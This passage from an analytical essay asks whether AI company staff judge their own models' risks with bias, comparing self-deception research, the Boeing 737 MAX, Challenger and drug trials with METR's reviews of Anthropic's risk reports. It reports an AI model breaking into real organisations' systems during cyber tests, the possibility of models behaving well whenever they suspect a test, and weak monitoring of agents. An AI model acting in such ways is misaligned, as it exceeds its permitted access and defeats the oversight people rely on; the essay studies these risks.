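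According to Bénabou, denial is most likely in projects that usually pay off but could end in disaster, and among people who cannot easily leave. Enron's employees held an average of 58 percent of their pension portfolios in the company's shares. They could have moved the money at almost any time, but most never did. AI staff can change jobs, and can sell their shares once they are allowed to, but neither would protect them from a global disaster caused by the models.

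However, outsiders have no exit either. METR's reviewers and the general public would die in the same catastrophe as Anthropic's staff, so the lack of an exit can't explain why employees would be more biased than outsiders. (Bénabou applies the same reasoning to global warming.) Employees differ because they take part in the project and because their money and careers depend on it.

The model also assumes that the project looks worthwhile before any bad news arrives. This is a strange assumption when *D* stands for human extinction, unless staff think the chance is tiny, the benefits are immense, or somebody else will build the AI anyway. Many of them do believe that somebody else will build it.

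Bénabou also predicts that workers end up sharing their manager's attitude to bad news, because a manager's delusions hurt workers far more than a worker's delusions hurt the manager. Realistic leaders could therefore make a company more realistic. The chief executives of several AI companies warn in public about extinction, but according to one researcher, most colleagues at OpenAI have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading. Either the leaders' warnings have not had much influence inside the company, or the staff have formed their views from what the leaders do.

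### Whether high stakes remove bias

These models show only that self-deception could survive enormous stakes. Experiments can raise the stakes to test whether it does, but the $3 that Moore and colleagues offered for an accurate valuation was too little to settle the question.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered much larger payments in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that test for four common errors: ignoring how common something is to begin with, sticking too close to an arbitrary number, failing to think through what would happen in each possible case, and trusting a quick intuition. Some students earned nothing for a right answer, some could earn the usual laboratory payment, and others could earn a hundred times that amount, which was more than a month's income.

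The students with the most at stake took 40 percent longer to answer but did only slightly better or no better. The money did not come close to removing the error in any of the four tasks. Any improvement came mainly from relying less on intuition. Experts who had forecast the results expected the money to help more than it did.

The students had a strong reason to be accurate, because their pay depended on their own answers. If stakes of this size barely helped even then, fear probably won't make an evaluator much more accurate when the evaluator has only a one in twenty chance of being heeded. The experiment shows that trying harder does little to correct errors of reasoning. But it didn't test whether trying harder reduces wishful thinking, because none of the wrong answers was more pleasant to believe than the right one.

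Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested wishful thinking in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024). Participants had to identify patterns on a screen, knowing that some patterns might be followed by an electric shock. They were worse at recognising the patterns that could bring a shock. The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to make out, and higher pay for accuracy reduced it only when extra effort could make the patterns clearer. Evidence about AI safety often stays unclear however hard people look.

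A shock is unpleasant but harmless. For dangers to life, Bénabou points to medicine, where many people avoid check-ups or refuse tests for HIV and for genes that raise the risk of certain cancers. Some refuse even when the test is anonymous and the country has universal health insurance, so fear of losing cover can't be the whole reason. A good many patients prefer not to know, even though their own lives are at stake and they alone decide whether to take the test.

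The 2008 financial crisis offers a test of experts' judgement when large sums of their own money were at stake. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the personal home purchases of mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans into bonds. Bénabou reports that these managers were more likely to buy a home at the peak of the bubble than lawyers or analysts who covered companies outside housing. They were also slower to sell when prices began to fall.

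The managers would hardly have bought houses at the top of the market if they had known that prices were about to collapse. Their purchases are good evidence that they were sincere, at least about the housing market, and equally good evidence that they were more wrong than people who knew less about mortgages. High bonuses might partly explain why a manager bought that year, which would make the purchase a weaker sign of belief, but they do not explain why managers kept their houses as prices fell.

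An AI evaluator who calls a model safe while staying in San Francisco, having children and saving for retirement is probably sincere. But the evaluator could still be wrong, like the mortgage managers, whose personal choices also suggested that they believed what they said.

Bénabou cites another study of the crisis, by Foote and colleagues, that may be even closer to the AI case. Banks kept many of the mortgage bonds on their own books and took huge losses. Their analysts understood fairly well what would happen to the bonds if house prices fell, but thought a fall was very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop across the country. AI company employees could make the same mistake in a risk report, by accurately describing what a model would do if it were hostile and then concluding on too little evidence that it isn't.

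### Physicists who might have destroyed the Earth

AI researchers are not the first experts to judge whether their own work could kill everyone. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island in 2000, some people feared that it might create a kind of matter that would crush the planet into a ball the size of a stadium. Physicists wrote two papers in response. Johnson (2009) describes what was wrong with those papers in *The Black Hole Case*, a study of how a court should handle such a dispute.

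Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that their calculation showed only that the Earth was unlikely to be destroyed very early in such a run, and was consistent with near-certain destruction later. The other paper came from four physicists whom the collider's own laboratory had asked for advice. Under one set of assumptions, they put the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error".

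A physicist thinking only of their own life might well be comfortable with a 1 in 5,000 chance of death, since Americans run about that risk on the roads every year or two. But with six billion people on Earth, that limit allowed for an expected 1.2 million deaths. Even an unbiased person who judges by their own survival will accept risks that are far too high for everybody together. After Kent wrote to them, the four revised the limit to 1 in 50,000, withdrew their opinion about what was acceptable, and thanked him.

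A collider disaster would have killed Kent as well as the physicists whose papers he checked, so fear of death can't have been what set him apart. He found the errors because he checked the arguments from outside. Both errors made the collider look safer than the calculations justified, but two errors are too few to show a bias, and carelessness could also explain them. The collider has now run for years without incident, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because nobody would be alive to record a disaster.

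Johnson argues that the pressure towards self-deception should be greatest in this situation, because few thoughts are more painful than that of having spent a career helping to destroy humanity. Social pressure made this pressure worse. Another physicist who criticised the risk assessments thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid associating them with the view that the collider might be dangerous.

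Physicists also have a remedy that AI companies could copy. Johnson describes a search for free quarks whose complicated calculations agreed very well with the charges that theory predicted. The researchers then added a random number to the data, repeated the work, and removed the number only at the end. The agreement disappeared. Safety staff could likewise grade transcripts without knowing whether they came from the model awaiting release or from one the company had already retired. This would help whatever the graders' motives, and would cost much less than paying a month's income per answer.

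### Fear that exaggerates danger

Fear can also make people overestimate a risk. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies in which workers both overestimated and underestimated danger. Construction workers overestimated the risk of tasks they seldom did or did not fully understand, and underestimated the risk of routine ones. Railway workers who coupled train cars similarly exaggerated the danger of tasks that had a bad reputation. A survey of 915 workers on eight Norwegian oil platforms found that they mostly associated risk with disasters and major accidents, and seldom with their everyday work.

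AI staff use current models all day, while superintelligence is unfamiliar and has a terrible reputation. This evidence suggests they would underestimate the danger of current models and overestimate the danger of superintelligence. That could explain why Hubinger judges the risk to be low now and high later, even if shares and loyalty had no influence on him. Both of his judgements could also be right. Still, the pattern suggests that a researcher who is alarmed about future models may not be vigilant about present ones, because familiarity with current models can reduce concern about them without reducing concern about later ones.

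Large stakes change how people behave, even if they do little to make a given estimate more accurate. The Nairobi students spent longer on each problem, and a safety team that spends 40 percent longer on its tests will run more of them. Danger to the public also attracts outsiders who want to check the work, as Kent did, while few volunteer to recheck an ordinary audit. Staff who don't trust their own estimates can also ask for a wider margin of safety, as Anthropic's staff seem to have done with the company's filters against biological weapons.

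Such caution requires the least sacrifice from the company when it addresses a single hazard that a filter can block. Holding back a whole model requires much more, and an employee who wants that has to persuade people who are equally afraid of dying but may think a rival's model is the greater danger.

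## Manufacturers' own engineers and scientists as a closer comparison

In several respects, AI company employees who evaluate their own company's models are more like a manufacturer's engineers and scientists than like fee-paid auditors. Test engineers at an aircraft maker and clinical scientists at a drug company also draw a salary from the company that sells the product, and may own some of its shares. They know the product well, see data that outsiders don't, and often take pride in what the company makes.

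Manufacturers' engineers and scientists also have advantages that AI staff mostly lack. Aircraft engineers can test a part against published standards, and a regulator has to approve a new aircraft or medicine before the company can sell it. Both industries can learn from a long record of failures. Even rocket engineers in the 1980s could work out a failure rate from 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. If company engineers misjudged safety despite these advantages, AI staff could easily do worse.

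### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives". They were supposed to act in the FAA's interest when they decided whether designs met its rules, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

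Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not recover. The most detailed account of how regulators approved the plane is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

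Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who each dealt directly with a contact at the agency. The later system let Boeing choose and manage its own representatives, and put Boeing managers between them and the FAA's experts. An engineer who had worked under both told The Seattle Times that people in the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The FAA also delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

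That month, more than 520 representatives, about a third of the total, answered an internal Boeing survey. Thirty-nine percent said they had experienced undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. In their comments, respondents mentioned workload, the schedule and the confusion of having two roles. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive about the 39 percent, he replied that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure.

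The survey measured pressure, which is different from bias. People feel pressured when a manager wants an answer they think is wrong, so the 39 percent who felt pressured had evidently kept their own opinion. Some of the other 61 percent may have felt no pressure because they had come to agree with their managers.

How representatives handled MCAS is more informative. In 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger it by mistake. In 2016, one questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Both problems were central to the later crashes, but colleagues mostly explained the concerns away, and neither concern reached the FAA.

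Other representatives went along with the company. In 2013, one agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. These representatives did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to.

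The committee blamed the crashes partly on Boeing's faulty assumptions about the design and about pilots. It also blamed financial pressure to compete with Airbus, a habit of concealing information, and the representatives' conflict of interest. It found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. One party's staff wrote the report, but an international panel commissioned by the FAA reached similar conclusions about weak oversight. Boeing did not pay the FAA's managers, so money from the company can't fully explain why they sided with it.

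The pressure continued after the crashes. The FAA alleged that Boeing managers had put undue pressure on representatives between September 2018 and May 2019. Several years later, it found that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing paid the $3.1 million in fines that the FAA proposed for this and hundreds of other violations, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety* (2026) reports that the agency nevertheless agreed in July 2026 to let Boeing certify all its 737 MAX and 787 planes again.

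Boeing's representatives at least had a formal duty to a public body, which few AI evaluators have. Boeing's experience suggests that such a duty is of little use unless evaluators can speak directly to the outside body and expect it to welcome bad news.

### Engineers' and managers' estimates for the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had let hot gas escape from one of its solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers at NASA, the US space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could expect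 to lose one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

The Shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39 percent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million. NASA changed the Shuttle after Challenger, so the risk was not the same on every flight, but the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was clearly much closer to the actual loss rate.

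Feynman also collected estimates for the Shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |

The managers were again the most optimistic, but the engineers also disagreed with one another. Rocketdyne's engineers estimated the risk to be about 33 times lower than NASA's engineers did, and at least 100 times lower than the independent engineer did. This suggests that bias isn't limited to managers, which matters here because AI company staff are in the same position as Rocketdyne's engineers.

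These are single figures, some from informal conversations, and Rocketdyne's engineers may have known more about their engines. No Shuttle was ever lost to a main engine failure, but we can't tell from that record who was right. Even if the engines had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the Shuttle on each flight, there would have been about a 1 in 4 chance of no such loss in 135 flights.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence but did not choose between them. They may have wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

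### The overruled engineers and Vaughan's explanation

Morton Thiokol made the Shuttle's boosters. On the evening before Challenger's launch, its engineers warned NASA by telephone that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing properly. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch, and the forecast was near freezing. NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it among themselves, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch, although engineers such as Roger Boisjoly still opposed it.

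The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage, and that this explained the launch more than any choice by Thiokol to put its business with NASA before safety. The designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, but it did so on some of the earliest Shuttle flights. Engineers studied the damage, decided it was within safe limits, and recommended flying again. When the next flights came back safely, they began to treat some erosion as normal, and later accepted more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

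In her account, managers were mostly following NASA's rules, and Thiokol's engineers had helped decide that the seal damage was acceptable. Budgets and schedules shaped what everyone thought was normal, but nobody calculated that a launch was worth risking seven lives. By the evening before the launch, the engineers were asking people who had seen many damaged seals to treat this risk as different. Their evidence was also ambiguous, because gas had leaked past the seals on a warm day too.

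Feynman had described the same drift. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion on an earlier flight, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. NASA had also relaxed its rules for the engines' turbine blades. The original rule was that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the engine awaiting approval. After blades cracked in tests, NASA allowed blades to run for as long as the one that had cracked earliest. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

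This resembles the moral seduction that Moore and colleagues described in auditors. If Vaughan is right, paying AI evaluators in cash instead of shares would leave an important cause of bias in place. Setting limits before testing and requiring a written reason for every change would do more to prevent that bias. Still, normalisation and commercial pressure can reinforce each other, because a company in a hurry has more reason to explain a fault away than to stop and fix it. One organisation's history can't show how much its standards would have slipped without a launch schedule.

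Feynman found that NASA had kept its standards in checking the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, treated any error as very serious and traced its cause. The group worked for the same agency as the managers who put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, which suggests that in-house experts can judge well if finding faults is their whole job. Their task was also easier than that of AI evaluators, because they could usually tell whether a program had done what its designers intended. Feynman reported that managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

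### Drug trials that the manufacturer pays for

Drug research provides better evidence of how common bias is, because many trials without company funding can serve as a comparison. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the findings of 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Industry-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to report favourable results on effectiveness (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent trials had favourable results, about 64 percent of sponsored trials would.

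Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials were as rigorous as other trials on most of the usual measures, including how well they assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer who checked only these features would have missed whatever made the sponsored results more favourable.

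Sponsors can influence a trial in ways that such checks miss. The reviewers identified several, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they "spin" the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). An AI company could likewise run every test competently but choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

The sponsored trials' conclusions also matched their results less often, though only six papers examined this. So part of the bias seems to have entered when someone interpreted the data. The corresponding step in an AI company's risk report is going from test results to a rating of "low".

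These figures are limited evidence about AI, because they concern drugs' effectiveness, which is closer to a model's capabilities than to its safety. The evidence on drugs' harms was too weak to show whether sponsorship made a difference. Companies may also pay for trials of better drugs, so some of their favourable results may be deserved.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders, to account for the possibility that manufacturers' drugs did better because they were better. For instance, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials that others had funded. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored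 the trial.

Most of this gap arose because manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published if their own drug had done well. Adding the unpublished trials made the gap much smaller, and it also shrank after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. The trials' measurable features, such as dose and length, did not explain it. The scientists who ran the trials may therefore have measured the drugs quite fairly, while their companies gave doctors a biased selection of the results.

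Not every field shows the effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found no link between industry involvement and the size of a treatment's effect. But industry funded 88 percent of those trials, leaving few others for comparison.

### When a company is more biased than its staff

In each of these industries, a company's conclusion could be more biased than its technical staff's estimates, because managers can add bias when they choose which estimates to believe. Staff bias is the average error in the evaluators' own estimates, and company bias is the error in what the company concludes from them.

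Suppose several evaluators independently estimate how often a model would succeed at a cyberattack. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but managers always use the most reassuring one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the company's figure will be too low by the following amounts on average.

| Number of evaluators | Staff bias | Company bias |
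|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | None | 5.6 points |
| 5 | None | 11.6 points |
| 10 | None | 15.4 points |

More evaluators would make an average more accurate, but here they make the company's figure less accurate, because managers have more estimates to choose from. Few managers would simply pick the most reassuring estimate, but one who readily accepts reassuring results and sends alarming ones back for more work will push the company's figure in the same direction, perhaps without noticing.

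The AI staff who resigned in 2026 mostly blamed their companies' haste, which fits this pattern. A company could ask its evaluators for a numerical estimate of a model's risk before managers see the draft risk report, and publish the range of answers beside its own rating. Outsiders could then see whether the company had judged the model safer than its evaluators did. They would still have to allow for any bias the evaluators shared, since Rocketdyne's engineers may have shared one.

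Managers are not always the more biased group. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, asked the head of the programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson later told Congress that when he said the military would stop in such a situation, his boss answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash. Managers also have to weigh costs that engineers can ignore, and overruling a warning is sometimes right.

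The distinction between experts and managers is also less clear at AI companies. Senior researchers often lead teams, help decide when a model is ready and own many shares. Some founded the company. The chief project engineer of Boeing's 737 MAX was in a similar position. He approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, and Boeing gave him stock that year to thank him for keeping to schedule. Someone who both produces the evidence and decides what to do about it is unlikely to misunderstand it as badly as NASA's managers did, but there may be no independent technical opinion to compare with the decision. Junior AI staff often own shares in their employer too, which NASA's engineers could not. If Samuel Marks of Anthropic is right, senior staff worry more than junior staff about future danger, which would be the opposite of the pattern at NASA.

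The 737 MAX and Challenger are famous because people died, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies ignore good warnings. Congress does not investigate the many times when managers overrule an engineer and the plane flies safely, or when they listen and avoid an accident. Four US aircraft manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own planes in 2018, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Most of those planes came from older designs, but the record makes it hard to argue that self-certification usually ends in disaster.

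The drug reviews are more useful for estimating how common bias is, because researchers did not choose the trials for having gone wrong. But their figures describe medicines, so a similar figure for AI would require companies and outsiders to assess the same models.

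## Company ratings and outside reviews of the same models

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments about how dangerous its own models are. Each time, METR judged the same models as Anthropic, partly from the same evidence, and published its disagreements. These reviews are the closest thing the AI industry has to drug researchers' comparison of sponsored and independent trials.

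### What bias would predict

If Anthropic's staff lean towards release, we would expect them to usually rate the danger lower than METR does and to be more confident in their ratings. We would also expect their mistakes to mostly make models look safer than they are. If Anthropic and METR simply disagree honestly, Anthropic would sometimes rate the danger higher, and their ratings would tend to converge once both had seen the same evidence.

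The gap between the company's estimates and METR's is an imperfect measure of the company's bias, because METR may be biased too. If the company's estimates miss the truth by *c* on average and METR's miss it by *m*, the average gap is *c* − *m*. Suppose the company puts a risk 6 percentage points too low, and METR puts it 4 points too low because it relies on evidence the company selected. The gap will be only 2 points. If METR instead puts the risk 3 points too high, the gap will be 9 points.

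The reviewer's task also affects the result. A company writes a risk report to argue that the risk is low, and a reviewer looks for weaknesses in that argument. Almost any weakness will make the models look more dangerous, so we would expect most of the criticism to point toward higher risk even if the company were unbiased.

### Five reviews and five agreements

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that models take on their own. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the later reviews covered automated research, in which AI systems do the work of scientists, including those who build AI.

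| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR's rating | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1: very low but not negligible | Low; endorsed Anthropic's assessment | Doubted some arguments and evidence |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6: very low but not negligible | Agreed | Less sure that Anthropic's tests would detect harmful aims |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models: very low | Very low | Found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
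| October 2026 | Harmful actions by models as of July 2026: low | Low, as a best guess | Gave different reasons and had less confidence |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of July 2026: low | Low | Thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR broadly accepted all five ratings, so there is no sign that Anthropic's ratings were far too low. But labels such as "low" can hide large differences. If "low" covered any chance of catastrophe between 0.1 and 1 percent, a company that privately estimated the chance at 0.15 percent would use the same label as a reviewer whose estimate was 0.9 percent, six times higher.

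A company and an outside reviewer can also agree because both lack the same information, so their agreement doesn't show that they saw everything relevant. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems during a test in January 2026. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so neither it nor METR knew about it when they rated the model's risk that spring. The incident might not have changed either rating, since the model had been told that it was in a simulation.

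### The staff survey and the May 2026 review

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of 16 of its own staff. According to the model's system card, none of them believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

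Five of them had first answered that it probably could or already did. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It described no similar follow-up with the eleven who had said no, although some of them could have misunderstood the question too. As with the expert who re-examined only alarms, the result could be too reassuring even if every correction was right.

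METR reviewed the argument in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

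The miscount favoured the company but barely changed the strength of the evidence. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could still think yes, at 95 percent confidence. With 15 employees, the figure is 18 percent. A single error is also weak evidence of bias, because a careless but impartial person's errors would favour the company about half the time.

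METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May, it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Some of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after the model's release, so METR's agreement is a good reason to think Anthropic's rating was right, but a weaker reason to think Anthropic judged the evidence well in February. If 95 of every 100 models are harmless, someone who calls every model safe will be right about 95 of them without examining any. That person's bias would show mainly in the quality of their arguments, and METR did criticise the quality of Anthropic's.

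A financial auditor who could not find enough evidence for a client's figures would have to say so in the audit opinion, which would be a serious matter for a listed company. METR's criticism had no such legal force, but Anthropic did plan to revise its report. METR accounted for the expected changes in an updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR advised readers to use the original review, which assessed the report as first received.

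METR also noticed that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research itself. Six months later, this had become their main disagreement.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report in August, covering its models as of 15 July. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether these models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low.

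The outside reviewers agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

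This difference in reasons matters because two people can give one model the same rating and still disagree completely about the next one. If a model is safe because it is weak, its successor may not be safe. There is more reason to expect a safe successor if training has given the model good aims.

Some of the disagreement is about how to combine uncertain evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe harmful aims that it does not know about and that affect their behaviour everywhere. The report draws on four kinds of evidence: earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the models actually received, and tests of their behaviour. Taken alone, each supports only the claim that such aims are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case if they are largely independent, but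 a much weaker one if they share a flaw, for example if a model has learned to behave well whenever it suspects a test. An honest reviewer and an honest company could disagree about how independent they are, but a company that hopes to release the model has a reason to treat them as independent.

The November review covered automated research and Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

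*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public version described research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

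Nothing in the public version was false, but a company that wanted its models to fall below the threshold would choose this wording, and it left out the uncertainty that might have worried readers. The company's private text included those doubts, so at least some people at Anthropic had taken them seriously. Any bias seems to have entered when the company decided what to publish, as happened with many of the drug trials.

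METR also made its own estimate of Anthropic's pace for October. This is better evidence than a review because METR did not start from a conclusion Anthropic had already written. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the estimate, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

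METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of this speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI caused four-fifths of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. That is slightly below the threshold, but the uncertainty is far larger than the difference, so fair-minded people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra, who was not part of the investigation, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

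Outsiders were not always more alarmed than the company about AI speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the independent researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in a system card, which was closer to METR's estimate than Greenblatt's forecast was. Anthropic had better information, but it also gains when investors believe that its research is accelerating.

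### Companies that gave the less convenient answer

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of harmful actions by its models from "very low" to "low", while acknowledging that "very low" was still plausibly defensible on the existing evidence. If bias had determined the rating, the company would have kept the old one, especially with a stock market listing three months away.

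ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also raised its rating for known biological and chemical weapons, after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. It describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low". METR had given February's rating for that risk as "very low", so Anthropic may have raised a third rating as well.

The gap in the biological safeguards is evidence both for and against bias. For eleven months, Anthropic overestimated how well its models were protected, an error that favoured release, but it then found the gap, disclosed it publicly and corrected its earlier rating. Few outsiders could have discovered the problem without the company's help, and METR's reviews covered other risks.

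Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other uncomfortable disclosures in the August report. In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources had worked without restrictions or monitoring. In another, Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic also included a section on the benefits of its operating at the frontier. Those benefits may be real, but they do not affect how likely a given model is to cause harm, and an auditor would not expect a statement of a client's debts to include the benefits of the client's work.

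OpenAI rated the cyberattack capabilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the most serious category in its safety framework. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating, even though it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start.

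OpenAI did not choose a lower category, so companies do not always underrate dangerous abilities. But bias may affect this kind of rating least, because outsiders can check it. An outside body can ask a model to break into a network, so a company that denied the ability could expect an embarrassing test result within weeks. Nobody can run such a test for a model's hidden aims, so a company has much more freedom to believe what suits it about them. A "Critical" rating also has some value as advertising for the model.

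### Disputed explanations for model incidents

A company can describe an incident accurately and still favour the more comfortable explanation for it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet.

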